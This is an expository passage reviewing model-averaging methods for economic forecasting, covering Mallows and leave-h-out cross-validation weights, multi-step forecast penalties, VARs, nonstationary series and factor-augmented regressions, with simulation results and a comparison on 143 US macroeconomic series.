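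Cheng, Ing and Yu (2015), in *Toward optimal model averaging in regression models with time series errors*, criticize a different condition, which restricts the list of candidate models much as the older proof of MMA's optimality does. They argue that it may exclude the candidates with the lowest expected loss. The restriction probably explains how leave-one-out weights can be optimal even though correlated errors bias the criterion. If every candidate is so small that its error comes almost entirely from omitted predictors, a mistake in the penalty for estimated coefficients barely affects the weights.

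Cheng and colleagues also object that the 2013 theorem leaves out feasible generalized least squares. When errors are correlated, ordinary least squares is usually not the most precise estimator. Generalized least squares first transforms the data so that the errors become uncorrelated, and it is feasible when the transformation comes from an estimate of the error covariances. After the transformation, the Mallows penalty is again twice the weighted number of parameters. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors and μ̂(w) the vector of combined fitted values, the weights minimise

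(y − μ̂(w))′Σ⁻¹(y − μ̂(w)) + 2 Σₘ wₘkₘ

Cheng and colleagues estimate Σ⁻¹ from the residuals of a large regression, essentially by regressing each residual on a limited number of preceding ones. They prove that the resulting weights are asymptotically optimal among averages of at most N nested candidates, with every non-zero weight above some small positive number. The errors must be independent of the predictors, which excludes regressions on past outcomes. The paper is purely theoretical, so it does not show how much the transformation helps in a sample of ordinary size.

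Many ordinary forecasting regressions fit neither of the settings that Zhang and colleagues cover. A regression of inflation on past unemployment, for example, is not an autoregression, and its predictor is not strictly exogenous because unemployment reacts to earlier inflation surprises. *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* proves a weaker result for a broader class. For stationary series and a fixed list of linear regressions, the JMA weights converge to fixed values as the sample grows.

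### The penalty for an h-step forecast

A central bank may need a forecast of inflation four quarters ahead. It can estimate a one-step regression and feed each forecast back in as if it were data, which gives an iterated forecast. Or it can regress inflation on predictors dated four quarters earlier, which gives a direct forecast. Write the direct regression as

yₜ = x′ₜ₋ₕβ + eₜ

where x contains k predictors and h now stands for the forecast horizon, not for leverage.

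Even if this regression is as good as possible, its errors are correlated, because eₜ contains everything unforeseen that happened during the h periods. Suppose yₜ = αyₜ₋₁ + uₜ, with independent shocks uₜ. The h-step error is then

eₜ = uₜ + αuₜ₋₁ + … + αʰ⁻¹uₜ₋ₕ₊₁

which is a moving average of order h − 1. Two errors have shocks in common if they are fewer than h periods apart, and otherwise none. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the errors for consecutive quarters share three of their four shocks. Direct regressions on past outcomes therefore combine the two complications that Zhang and colleagues treated separately, correlated errors and lagged outcomes.

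The consequences for model choice and averaging are the subject of Hansen (2010), in *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*. Let β̂ be the least squares estimate and σ̂² the average squared residual. Each residual equals eₜ − x′ₜ₋ₕ(β̂ − β), and squaring and averaging gives

E(σ̂²) = σ² − (2/n)E(A) + E[(x′ₜ₋ₕ(β̂ − β))²], with A = Σₜ eₜx′ₜ₋ₕ(β̂ − β)

The quantity A measures how far the estimated regression has followed the errors in the sample. A future error has no influence on β̂, so the MSFE of a new forecast has the first and last terms but not the middle one. The difference between the two is the optimism of the in-sample fit, (2/n)E(A). In large samples,

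MSFE ≈ E(σ̂²) + 2σ²B/n, with B = tr(Q⁻¹Ω)/σ²

Here B is Hansen's symbol for the penalty, not the squared bias B in the two-candidate formula. Q is E(xₜx′ₜ), and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Ω is the sum of the covariances between xₜ₋ₕeₜ and the same product j periods earlier or later, for every j up to h − 1.

For one-step forecasts with constant error variance, Ω is σ²Q. Q⁻¹Ω/σ² is then the identity matrix, so B equals k and the formula gives the Mallows penalty. For longer horizons, Ω also contains the covariances between neighbouring periods, so the number of parameters is generally the wrong penalty.

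A special case shows how wrong it can be. Suppose first that the predictors and the errors are independent of each other. Each covariance in Ω then splits into a part for the predictors and a part for the errors, and

B = k + 2 Σⱼ tr(Q⁻¹E(xₜx′ₜ₋ⱼ)) corr(eₜ, eₜ₋ⱼ), for j = 1, …, h − 1

Next, let the predictors be independent of each other and let each follow a first-order autoregression with coefficient ρ. The trace is then kρʲ. Finally, let the error be a moving average with equal coefficients on its h shocks. Errors j periods apart have h − j of these shocks in common, so their correlation is 1 − j/h. Substituting both gives

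B = k[1 + 2 Σⱼ ρʲ(1 − j/h)]

With k = 4, h = 4 and ρ = 0.9, the sum is 0.675 + 0.405 + 0.182 = 1.262, and B is 4 × (1 + 2 × 1.262) = 14.1, compared with 4 in the usual penalty. As ρ approaches 1, B approaches kh, which is 16 here. The next table gives B for four predictors at other horizons.

| Horizon h | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | Limit as ρ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 8.3 | 14.1 | 16 |
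| 8 | 4 | 10.0 | 24.7 | 32 |
| 12 | 4 | 10.7 | 32.9 | 48 |

The penalty rises only if both series are persistent. If the predictors are uncorrelated over time, overlapping errors make no difference at any horizon. Economic predictors such as interest rates and unemployment are usually very persistent, so the last two columns are the relevant ones for much of macroeconomic forecasting.

The mistake has a large effect on the weights. Take two candidates, a forecast of zero and a regression on four worthless predictors, with h = 4 and ρ = 0.9. If the regression lowers the sum of squared residuals by D, MMA gives it a weight of 1 − 4σ²/D. Worthless predictors lower the sum by σ²B = 14.1σ² on average. At that value, MMA gives the regression a weight of 0.72, whereas a penalty of 14.1 gives it the correct weight of zero. Leave-one-out weights are wrong by about as much, because leaving out one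 observation corrects for only 4 of the 14.1.

Hansen notes that the usual penalty is correct in the setting of the classic theorems on AIC and similar criteria, which concern autoregressions whose number of lags grows with the sample. The choice there is between k and k + 1 lags, with k large. Roughly speaking, a very distant lag adds only what the nearer lags do not already contain, and this remainder is nearly uncorrelated over time, as in the column for ρ = 0. The distortion is therefore worst for the short lists of persistent predictors that forecasters often use.

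### Leaving out a block of observations

One could estimate Ω and correct the penalty. Hansen prefers to leave out more observations, which requires no estimate of Ω. Let ẽₜ(m) be candidate m's error in predicting yₜ from a regression estimated without the observations t − h + 1, …, t + h − 1. Leave-h-out averaging takes the weights in the unit simplex that minimise

CVh(w) = (1/n) Σₜ (Σₘ wₘẽₜ(m))²

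The criterion is quadratic in the weights, so the forecaster can use the same quadratic program as for JMA.

The omitted window is made up of 2h − 1 observations, the one to predict and h − 1 on each side. Hansen writes 2h + 1 several times, but this is a slip, because with h = 1 the method must reduce to leaving out one observation, not three. Liao and Tsay give the correct number and note that the window is shorter near the ends of the sample.

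The window has this width because that is enough to make the unwanted part of the criterion zero. That part is a sum over pairs of periods, and each term multiplies the weight of one period's outcome in the other's held-out prediction by the covariance of the two errors. If the periods are fewer than h apart, the window makes the weight zero. If they are h or more apart, the errors share no shocks, so the covariance is zero. This extends the zero-diagonal argument from a single entry in each row to a band of entries.

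Computing the held-out errors literally takes a separate regression for every period and candidate, but a version of the leverage shortcut avoids this. Let X be the matrix of all predictors, X_block its rows in the window, and ê_block the ordinary residuals there. Define

P_block = X_block(X′X)⁻¹X′_block

ẽ_block = (I − P_block)⁻¹ ê_block

The leave-h-out error for period t is the middle element of ẽ_block. The reasoning is the same as for the jackknife residual, with P_block in place of the leverage. The two formulas are identical when h = 1.

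Suppose the five observations in the earlier worked example are five consecutive periods and h = 2. To predict the fourth, with x = 1 and y = −1, we leave out the last three. In candidate 2, their residuals are 0, −2 and 1, and P_block has the rows (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.6). The formula gives held-out errors of −5, −10 and −10, and the middle one is the leave-h-out error for the fourth observation. As a check, the two remaining points lie on the line 5 + 4x, which predicts 9 at x = 1, so the error is −1 − 9 = −10. The leave-one-out error for the same observation was −2.86.

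The method inverts a matrix with 2h − 1 rows for each period. When the horizon is long and the candidate small, it is cheaper to use an equivalent formula from Hansen's paper, which inverts a matrix with k rows instead:

ẽₜ = êₜ + x′ₜ₋ₕ(X′X − X′_block X_block)⁻¹X′_block ê_block

A wide window also leaves fewer observations for estimation. In the example, with 50 observations, the window removes 7 at h = 4 and 23 at h = 12. At h = 12 the criterion is therefore based on regressions estimated on 27 observations, whereas the forecaster will use all 50. Those regressions are much less precise than the full-sample ones, so the weights probably favour small models too much. Hansen's large-sample argument does not account for this effect.

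Hansen labels the paper preliminary and its proofs sketches. The proofs state no detailed conditions, and Hansen notes in the proof of the MSFE formula that one step needs more careful justification. That step assumes that the estimation error matters as much at the latest predictor values as at the average values in the sample. The theorem for the new criterion shows that the expected value of CVh equals the MSFE plus a remainder that vanishes as n grows. This result is too weak to justify recommending CVh, since the in-sample error has the same property. The proof contains the more useful result that the remainder is of order n^(−3/2), and so smaller than the correction 2σ²B/n.

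### Hansen's simulations with 50 observations

The first simulation finds the best possible weight and does not test a method for estimating it. The data follow a first-order autoregression, and the forecaster averages a least squares forecast with a forecast of zero. For one-step forecasts, the best weight on least squares is close to 1 for every autoregressive coefficient that Hansen shows. It falls as the horizon lengthens, and at 12 steps it is close to zero unless the series is extremely persistent. The best weight for the same series can therefore differ greatly between horizons, which is a reason to estimate the weights separately for each one.

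The other simulations compare five methods: least squares on all the predictors, selection by leave-one-out and by leave-h-out cross-validation, and averaging by each of the two criteria. Selection and averaging both use two candidates, the full regression and a forecast of zero. In one design, the horizon is 4 and there are eight predictors, an intercept and seven AR(1) processes with coefficient 0.9. Only the intercept has a nonzero coefficient, and Hansen varies its size. The errors are moving averages with equal coefficients, as in the special case, so we can compute the penalty. The intercept contributes 4 and each other predictor contributes 3.52, which gives B ≈ 28.7 instead of 8. Leave-h-out averaging had the lowest MSFE for every size of the intercept, by what Hansen calls a substantial margin.

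In the last design, the data again follow a first-order autoregression, and the full regression has an intercept and three lags. Leave-h-out averaging had the lowest MSFE at horizons of 4, 8 and 12, except at a horizon of 4 with a very persistent series. The methods were fairly close at a horizon of 4, but at long horizons with high persistence, both leave-h-out methods had much lower MSFE than both leave-one-out methods.

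These designs suit the new criterion well because the predictors are useless or nearly so in many of the settings, and one of the two candidates is a forecast of zero. A method that underpenalises the large regression can therefore forecast much worse. The differences would presumably be smaller with ten candidates of similar size. But the ranking agrees with the theory, and it holds in a sample as small as those macroeconomists often have.

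### Vector autoregressions

Liao and Tsay proved the theorem that Hansen's paper lacks, in the more general setting of vector autoregressions (VARs), which forecast several variables together by regressing each on the past values of all of them. The candidate models are VARs with 1 to p̄ lags. All the variables share one set of model weights, and the criterion weights their errors by the inverse of an estimated error covariance matrix. This keeps a variable from dominating merely because of its units and accounts for correlations between the equations' errors.

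Liao and Tsay (2020) propose two methods for averaging vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts. The first chooses weights for one-step forecasts by a multivariate Mallows criterion, then iterates forward to reach longer horizons. The second estimates direct regressions for each horizon and chooses their weights by leave-h-out cross-validation. For stationary infinite-order VARs with independent, identically distributed shocks, they prove that the Mallows weights are asymptotically optimal one step ahead and that the leave-h-out weights are asymptotically optimal at every fixed horizon. They conjecture that the iterated Mallows forecasts do not achieve the lowest possible loss beyond one step, but leave the proof for later work.

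The theorem is less informative than it looks because, in the usual cases, its conditions hold only if the list of models stops well short of the best lag length. One condition is that p̄/ξ goes to zero, where p̄ is the number of lags in the longest VAR and ξ is again the sample size times the lowest expected loss. At the best single lag length, variance is usually a large part of the loss. Once the list includes that length, ξ cannot be much larger than it, so p̄/ξ does not go to zero.

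The same condition makes the penalty irrelevant in the limit, because the correction for estimated coefficients is at most a multiple of p̄, which is negligible relative to ξ. Leave-h-out, leave-one-out and Mallows weights for direct forecasts differ mainly in this correction, so all three should be asymptotically optimal under these assumptions. Liao and Tsay infer from the bias of the Mallows criterion that its weights are not optimal for direct multi-step forecasts. This does not seem to follow, because a bias this small does not prevent asymptotic optimality. The case for leaving out a block rests on Hansen's calculation of the bias and on simulations.

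Liao and Tsay call this kind of optimality somewhat weak because it holds for each fixed process as the sample grows, but not uniformly over all processes. A method that has it can therefore still perform poorly in small samples. It also doesn't distinguish their methods from AIC and its relatives, which share it for one-step forecasts.

Their loss also measures accuracy at the predictor values in the sample, and they rely on stationarity to extend the result to the next forecast. In *Model averaging prediction for time series models*, Liao, Zou and colleagues (2021) studied forecast error directly for a single series. They proved that weights from a generalized Mallows criterion achieve the lowest possible out-of-sample error in an infinite-order autoregression, with candidate models whose size may grow with the sample.

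The simulations of Liao and Tsay show when direct forecasts are worth using. They generated two related series with one autoregressive lag and a moving-average part whose size they varied. A VAR with one lag is correctly specified when there is no moving-average part, but every short VAR is badly misspecified when that part is large. They drew 2,500 samples for each setting, with 100, 200 or 500 periods, horizons up to 12, and 3 to 15 candidate models.

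With 100 periods and little or no moving-average part, iterated methods generally forecast more accurately, and the iterated Mallows average was the best when a VAR with one lag was the correct model. Direct regressions had no bias to remove there, and they estimate their coefficients less precisely. With the largest moving-average part and at most three lags, leave-h-out averaging was clearly better at horizons 5 to 11, with a mean squared forecast error up to 31% lower than that of the iterated Mallows average. With up to 10 lags, leave-h-out averaging was still better except at horizons 11 and 12. With up to 15 lags, the iterated Mallows average was slightly better at every horizon except the first, because long VARs approximate the moving-average part well and the bias disappears.

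Leave-h-out averaging mainly helps when all the candidate models have too few lags. A forecaster who can include long lags may do as well or better with iterated forecasts, even though the Mallows weights are optimal only for one-step forecasts. In the settings with little misspecification and at most five candidates, equal weights on the iterated forecasts did about as well as the Mallows weights.

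### Series that are not stationary

The theory for leave-h-out weights assumes stationary series, but price levels, output and many interest rates drift or trend. For these series, the first step to fail is the one Hansen flagged, which treats accuracy within the sample as a measure of forecast accuracy. Suppose a candidate model fits a straight line through time. Its estimation variance averages 2σ²/n over the sample but is about 4σ²/n in the first period after the sample ends. A criterion that measures accuracy within the sample therefore overstates how well the trend regression forecasts, whatever the choice of window.

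If the series drifts at random, without a fixed trend, the problem can be milder. Lin (2023), in *Model Averaging Prediction for Possibly Nonstationary Autoregressions*, studied infinite-order autoregressions that become stationary after the forecaster takes differences d times. A stationary series has d = 0 and a random walk has d = 1. For a one-step forecast from a candidate with k ≥ d lags, the MSFE in excess of σ² is approximately

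σ²(k + d²)/n + squared bias

The drift adds σ²d²/n to the error of every candidate with at least d lags. Because this amount is the same for all of them, the comparison between them is the same as for a stationary series, and the usual penalty remains correct. Candidates with fewer than d lags cannot follow the drift, and Lin proves that their estimated weights go to zero, so the forecaster does not need to know d.

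Lin shows that Hansen's Mallows criterion and two related criteria, one based on AIC and one on a similar criterion by Shibata, give asymptotically optimal weights in this setting. The theorem covers one-step forecasts but not cross-validation. Lin's condition linking the number of candidates to the loss is milder than those of Zhang and colleagues or Liao and Tsay, and it allows the candidates to include the best lag length. But a separate limit keeps the number of lags below n^(1/3) when d is 0 or 1, and below n^(1/7) when d is 2. With 1,000 observations, these limits are roughly 10 and 3 lags. If the squared bias falls off like 1/k, the best length grows like √n, which is faster than either limit allows.

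The hard case in practice is a series that is close to a random walk but is not one. One natural candidate model imposes the random walk and forecasts only the changes, while another estimates the persistence from the data. Hansen (2010), in *Averaging estimators for autoregressions with a near unit root*, compared the forecast error from using either model alone, choosing between them with a test or a selection criterion, and averaging them. Kejriwal and Yu (2021), in *Generalized forecast averaging in autoregressions with a near unit root*, combined Mallows averaging with feasible generalized least squares, which estimates the trend more precisely, again for one-step-ahead forecasts.

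As described above, when the data have trends, the error within the sample no longer approximates the error of the forecast. For longer horizons, Kejriwal, Nguyen and Yu (2022), in *Multistep Forecast Averaging with Stochastic and Deterministic Trends*, therefore choose the weights by accumulated prediction errors. This criterion sums the errors of successive forecasts, each made only from earlier data, so it measures how well the weights extrapolate. Forward validation, which forecasters use when relationships change over time, works on the same principle.

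## Factor-augmented forecasting

The candidate regressions so far use a short list of predictors, but macroeconomic forecasters can choose from hundreds of series. A regression on 109 of them, estimated on 195 quarters, would add about 0.56σ² to the squared forecast error through estimation variance alone. Much of that added error brings no extra information, because the series overlap. In a recession, for example, employment, production and retail sales fall together.

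A factor-augmented regression replaces the many series with a few common factors, which are unobserved variables that drive most of the series at once. James Stock and Mark Watson popularized the method in 2002, according to *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026). The set of series is called a panel. If Xᵢₜ is series i in period t, the model is

Xᵢₜ = λᵢ′Fₜ + eᵢₜ

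where Fₜ contains the r factors, the loadings λᵢ measure how strongly series i responds to each factor, and eᵢₜ is the part specific to that series. From here on, N is the number of series and T the number of periods. The forecaster then regresses the outcome h periods ahead on current and past outcomes and on current and past factors.

Even after condensing a large panel of predictors into a few factors, a forecaster must choose which factors to use. Principal components, the usual way of estimating factors, ranks them by how much of the panel's variation they explain. The first factor may be useless for forecasting inflation, while the fourth may be important. The right number of lags is also unknown. The forecaster therefore still has many candidate models, and can average them.

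### From the panel to the combined forecast

Cheng and Hansen (2015), in *Forecasting with factor-augmented regression*, applied Mallows and leave-h-out averaging to this setting. (Xu Cheng is not the Cheng of the paper on time series errors.) Their procedure has the following steps:

1. Transform the series, usually with logarithms or differences, so that they are stationary.
2. Estimate the number of factors with an information criterion that Bai and Ng proposed in 2002.
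3. Compute the factors. If X is the matrix with T rows and N columns that holds the panel, they are the r eigenvectors of XX′/(TN) with the largest eigenvalues, multiplied by √T. The first is the time series that accounts for as much of the panel's variance as possible. The next accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on.
4. List M candidate regressions. Each uses its own subset of the intercept, the current and past outcomes, and the current and past factors.
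5. Estimate every candidate by least squares, with the estimated factors in place of the true ones.
6. Find the weights in the unit simplex that minimize the Mallows criterion, for one-step forecasts, or the leave-h-out criterion, for any horizon.
7. Put the latest values of the predictors into each candidate and add up the weighted forecasts.

The candidate models can be nested or non-nested, but there are usually too many subsets of predictors to include them all. Cheng and Hansen's simplest set of candidates starts with an intercept-only model and adds one predictor at a time.

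Principal components recover the factors only up to an invertible linear transformation, because any such transformation of them fits the panel equally well. A candidate model that includes all the factors gives the same forecasts under every transformation, but the forecasts of a candidate that includes only some of them depend on which transformation the eigenvectors give.

The leave-h-out criterion re-estimates the regression coefficients for each omitted block, but it estimates the factors only once, from the whole panel. The fast formula for the held-out errors therefore still works. If the panel includes the series being forecast, its omitted values help determine the factors, so a little information leaks into the held-out forecasts. With a hundred series in the panel, the effect is presumably negligible.

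### The generated-regressor problem

An estimated factor is a generated regressor, a predictor that was itself estimated in an earlier step. Econometricians have known since a 1984 paper by Adrian Pagan that such predictors distort the usual inference about coefficients. For example, suppose one factor has variance 1 and each of 100 series equals the factor plus independent noise with variance 4. The estimated factor is then essentially the average of the series, which equals the true factor plus an error with variance 0.04.

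If y = βF + ε, the coefficient on the estimated factor converges to β/1.04 instead of β as the number of periods grows. With β = 1 and an error variance of 1, the coefficient is too small by 0.4 standard errors when T = 100, and by nearly 4 standard errors when T = 10,000. This bias is generally proportional to 1/N and the standard error to 1/√T, so their ratio is proportional to √T/N. Bai and Ng showed in 2006 that one can treat estimated factors as observed for inference if √T/N goes to zero. In 2014, Gonçalves and Perron derived a formula for the bias that remains when it does not.

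A forecaster does not need β, though. The latest estimated factor contains the same kind of error as the past values, so β/1.04 is the right coefficient for it. The noise still adds 0.038β² to the MSFE, but it adds the same amount to the in-sample squared residuals, so a criterion built from those residuals accounts for it. Cheng and Hansen describe this as symmetric inflation of the forecast error and the criterion.

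Without lagged outcomes, the argument is exact. Let Ẑₘ be the matrix of candidate m's predictors, including estimated factors. The combined fitted values are

μ̂(w) = P̂(w)y, with P̂(w) = Σₘ wₘẐₘ(Ẑₘ′Ẑₘ)⁻¹Ẑₘ′

The factors are eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the panel alone, so P̂(w) does not depend on y, and the fitted values are linear in y. If we hold the panel fixed, the estimated factors are ordinary predictors. The true mean βF is not an exact combination of them, but Mallows averaging does not require any candidate model to be exactly right. If the errors have equal variances, are uncorrelated over time and are unrelated to the panel, the Mallows criterion is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss plus σ² at any sample size, and Hansen's 2007 optimality theorem still applies. This holds even for a panel of ten series, where the factors and forecasts would be poor but the weights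 would still be appropriate for the available factors.

Most forecasting regressions do include past outcomes, and then P̂(w) depends on y. For this case, Cheng and Hansen give a large-sample argument, which splits the Mallows criterion into

C(w) = L(w) + (1/T) Σₜ εₜ² + (2/√T) r₁(w) − (2/T) r₂(w)

The remainder r₁(w) = μ′(I − P̂(w))ε/√T reflects chance correlation between the errors and the part of the mean that the average fails to capture. The second, r₂(w) = ε′P̂(w)ε − σ̂² Σₘ wₘkₘ, is the fit's actual optimism minus the penalty for it. Cheng and Hansen show that r₁ converges to a normal variable with mean zero, and r₂ to a weighted sum of chi-square variables minus their means. Both limits have mean zero, and in this sense the criterion is an asymptotically unbiased estimate of the MSFE.

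Replacing the true factors with estimates changes r₁ and r₂ by amounts that vanish as N and T grow, and neither has to grow faster than the other. Inference is different because a confidence interval for β is valid only if the bias from estimating the factors vanishes faster than the standard error. The remainders r₁ and r₂ depend instead on how strongly the errors in the factors correlate with the forecast errors. The size of the factor errors affects the loss L(w), which the criterion is supposed to measure.

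The corresponding theorem for leave-h-out averaging covers any fixed horizon and allows error variances that depend on the predictors. Cheng and Hansen also explain why the criterion seems natural. A forecast of period T + h uses predictors from period T, but the latest regression row with an observed outcome uses predictors from T − h. The estimation sample therefore omits every row less than h periods before the one to be forecast. A real h-step forecast error is thus a leave-h-out error, and the criterion averages earlier errors of the same form.

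### Limits of the theory

Cheng and Hansen prove no optimality result for regressions with lagged outcomes, as they acknowledge in the abstract. Their theorems hold for a fixed number of candidate models and, like the earlier arguments about unbiasedness, only for weights fixed in advance. They argue that Mallows averaging is still reasonable because the loss converges to a positive number unless all the weight is on the true model, while the remainder terms go to zero.

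The leave-h-out theorem has the same weakness as Hansen's 2010 theorem, since in-sample squared error also satisfies the leave-h-out theorem. The Mallows theorem is more informative because it treats the penalty separately.

The theory also assumes that the forecaster knows the number of factors, that no candidate uses more factors than that, and that all of them are strong. A strong factor influences a substantial share of the panel however large the panel becomes. In the example above, suppose only 10 of the 100 series respond to the factor. Even a forecaster who knew which ten would estimate the factor with an error variance of 0.4 instead of 0.04, and the resulting loss would rise from 0.038β² to 0.29β². Jiang, Uematsu and Yamagata (2025), in *Bias Correction in Factor-Augmented Regression Models with Weak Factors*, study how weak factors bias the regression coefficients and how to reduce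 the bias.

*Model Selection in Factor-Augmented Regressions with Estimated Factors* (Djogbenou, 2017) seems at first to contradict the advice to ignore factor estimation error. It shows that this error adds a term of order 1/min(N, T) to the leave-one-out score. If the panel has far fewer series than periods, this term outweighs the differences in score due to the number of coefficients. In a simulation where two of four factors mattered, leave-one-out selection very often chose more factors than necessary. Factor estimation error made this more frequent, and a larger panel made it less frequent.

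Djogbenou, however, aims to find the smallest set of estimated factors that contains the relevant ones. That is a different task from forecasting well, much as BIC and AIC serve different purposes. Some of the additional term is presumably a real difference in forecast accuracy, which a forecaster wants the score to include. The rest is noise, which unbiasedness in large samples does not remove.

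The remedies for selection also suit that other aim. Djogbenou's version of cross-validation estimates the regression on only about min(N, T)^(3/4) periods and predicts the others. With N = T = 100, it estimates on 32 periods and so favours small models far more than a forecaster with 100 periods should. Groen and Kapetanios (2013) instead modify the standard selection criteria to allow for factor estimation error, but Djogbenou finds that their version of BIC tends to choose too few factors in small samples.

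### Simulations with four factors and with many

Cheng and Hansen simulated panels of 100 series over 100 periods, with 10,000 repetitions. The series depend on four factors, each a first-order autoregression with a coefficient between 0.2 and 0.8. Only two of the factors affect the outcome, through their current values and two lags. The forecaster has to estimate the number of factors. The candidate models are nested. The smallest has only an intercept, and larger ones add the current outcome and up to four lags of it, then the factors and up to four lags of each. With four estimated factors, the largest model has 26 coefficients.

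Leave-h-out averaging had the lowest MSFE in nearly every setting, and MMA was usually second. For one-step forecasts the two performed about equally well, and they beat the other methods except when the factors had almost no effect on the outcome. The other methods included AIC, BIC, selection by cross-validation, equal weights and approximate Bayesian model averaging, which bases the weights on each candidate's BIC.

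The leave-h-out method gained most at long horizons with strongly correlated errors. In these designs the error is a moving average of h shocks, and π controls how slowly the effect of a shock fades. At h = 8 and π = 0.8, the MSFE of leave-h-out averaging was 80% of the full regression's. This was about 3% lower than the MSFE of MMA, 7% lower than that of Bayesian averaging, and 10% lower than that of selection by BIC or cross-validation.

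A 3% advantage over MMA is modest, given how wrong the parameter count can be at long horizons. With these errors, the multi-step penalty formula implies that a regression on one current factor needs 1.4 times the usual penalty if the factor's autoregressive coefficient is 0.2, and 4.1 times if it is 0.8. The required penalty grows more slowly when the regression also includes lags of the factor, because each lag mostly repeats information in the nearer ones. That probably keeps MMA's mistake small here.

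Equal weights performed well when the list allowed four lags and badly with other limits, especially with none, probably because the arrangement of the list determines how much they shrink each coefficient. Without lags, there are six candidates, and the last factor on the list appears in just one of them. Equal weights then shrink its coefficient to a sixth of the least squares estimate, even if it is one of the two factors that matter. With four lags, there are 26 candidates, and every current factor appears in at least 17 of them, so the shrinkage is much milder.

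The original experiment used four factors, a convenient number for the theory. Cheng and Hansen (2016) later repeated it in *Comment* with 20 and 40 factors, still with N = T = 100. With 20 factors and one-step forecasts, BIC and Bayesian averaging were better when the signal was weak, and leave-h-out averaging was better when it was strong. At h = 4, leave-h-out averaging was best in nearly all settings. With 40 factors, BIC and Bayesian averaging did relatively better, and the methods were nearly tied at h = 4.

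The discussion also used a design by Carrasco and Rossi with 100 series, one-step forecasts and no lags. With 50 relevant factors and 50 periods, leave-h-out averaging had a clearly lower MSFE than BIC or Bayesian averaging. The advantage was smaller with 100 periods and disappeared with 200. Some of Carrasco and Rossi's own methods, which shrink the coefficients of a large regression, forecast even better with 50 periods. Cheng and Hansen conclude that cross-validation averaging continues to "dominate various popular alternatives" when there are many factors, but their results with 40 factors do not really support this.

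### Forecasts of 143 US series

The test on real data extends a comparison in *Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors* (Stock and Watson, 2012). That comparison uses 143 US quarterly series from 1960 to 2008, including output, employment, prices, interest rates and exchange rates. Stock and Watson computed the principal components from 109 detailed series, leaving out aggregates such as total output that are sums of other series, and then forecast each of the 143 series separately.

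Every candidate model in Cheng and Hansen's version contains four lags of the outcome and between 0 and 50 principal components. This range goes beyond the theory, which does not allow more components than there are true factors. The benchmark is a regression on the first five components, which Stock and Watson describe as hard to beat. Every quarter, Cheng and Hansen re-estimate the models and the weights on the latest 100 quarters and forecast 1, 2 or 4 quarters ahead. The forecasts cover 1985 to 2008.

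The other comparison uses cross-validated errors for 1985 to 2008, with up to 100 components. For each method and horizon, the table gives the ratio of the method's root mean squared error to that of the benchmark five-factor regression, as a median over the 143 series. A median below 1 means that the method beat the benchmark for more than half of the series.

| Method | Rolling, h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 4 | Cross-validated, h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 4 |
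|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-h-out averaging (CVAh) | 1.003 | 0.992 | 0.985 | 0.992 | 0.981 | 0.958 |
| JMA | 1.003 | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.961 |
| MMA | 1.009 | 1.004 | 1.007 | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.966 |
| Equal weights | 1.030 | 1.011 | 0.999 | 1.022 | 1.004 | 0.978 |
| Bayesian averaging | 1.014 | 1.009 | 1.014 | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.964 |
| Logit shrinkage | 1.027 | 1.019 | 1.022 | 0.987 | 0.976 | 0.964 |
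| All components, least squares | 1.110 | 1.087 | 1.066 | 1.084 | 1.080 | 1.051 |

In the rolling forecasts, leave-h-out averaging did best of these methods, but its gains over the five-factor forecasts are tiny. Its median error is 1.5% lower at h = 4 (3% in squared error) and 0.3% higher at h = 1. Leaving out a block instead of a single observation lowers the median error by 0.9% at h = 4 and makes no difference at h = 1, where the two methods are the same. Cheng and Hansen report no standard errors for these medians, and the 92 four-quarter forecasts overlap, so they provide only about 23 separate years of evidence. With windows of 75 and 125 quarters, the medians for leave-h-out averaging at h = 4 were 0.988 and 0.983, so the ranking does not seem to depend on the window length. Forecasters have little guidance in choosing that length. According to *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models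 with Structural Instabilities*, earlier procedures for choosing it do not account for estimated factors.

Leave-h-out averaging did less well in the cross-validated comparison, where logit shrinkage beat it at the median for h = 1 and h = 2 and lost at h = 4. Logit shrinkage keeps all the components and multiplies each coefficient by a factor between 0 and 1, which rises with the coefficient's t-statistic (its size relative to its standard error). Averaging nested regressions also shrinks the coefficients. Because principal components are uncorrelated, a component has the same coefficient in every regression that includes it, so its shrinkage factor is the total weight on those regressions. Later components appear in fewer regressions, so the factors can't rise along the list. If the ninth component is useless and the tenth is valuable, a nested average must still give the ninth at least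 as large a factor as the tenth, whereas logit shrinkage can shrink the ninth almost to zero and keep most of the tenth.

Cheng and Hansen stress that leave-h-out averaging improved on the benchmark by at least 1.9% for three quarters of the series at h = 4. They write that no shrinkage method beat the benchmark for as many as three quarters of the series. But in their table, logit shrinkage and Bayesian averaging have upper quartiles of relative error of 0.998 and 0.999, so both did, though by as little as 0.2% and 0.1%.

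Stock and Watson point out that cross-validated errors are too low, because each method's parameters are tuned on the same errors that measure its performance. Rolling errors are arguably too high, because 100 quarters give imprecise estimates of those parameters. Stock and Watson conclude that the typical shrinkage method is about as accurate as the five-factor regression at every horizon. The bias in the cross-validated errors may be larger for leave-h-out averaging, which chooses up to 101 weights, than for logit shrinkage, which has two parameters.

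Stock and Watson also report results for an autoregression with four lags and no factors, which Cheng and Hansen's tables omit. Its median relative errors in the rolling forecasts are 1.007, 0.990 and 0.980 at horizons 1, 2 and 4. At the two longer horizons, its median is lower than that of leave-h-out averaging, although it is the smallest of the candidate models being averaged. For the typical series, a forecaster could have done as well without using the panel.

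Averaging does give some protection against large errors. At h = 4 the upper quartile of the relative errors is 1.012 for leave-h-out averaging and 1.020 for the autoregression, and at h = 1 the values are 1.016 and 1.041. For some series, dropping the factors makes the forecasts much worse. For the seven unemployment series, the autoregression's median error is 14% above that of the five-factor benchmark at h = 1 and 22% above it at h = 4. For the 37 price series, the autoregression is as good as the benchmark at h = 1 and 3% better at h = 4.

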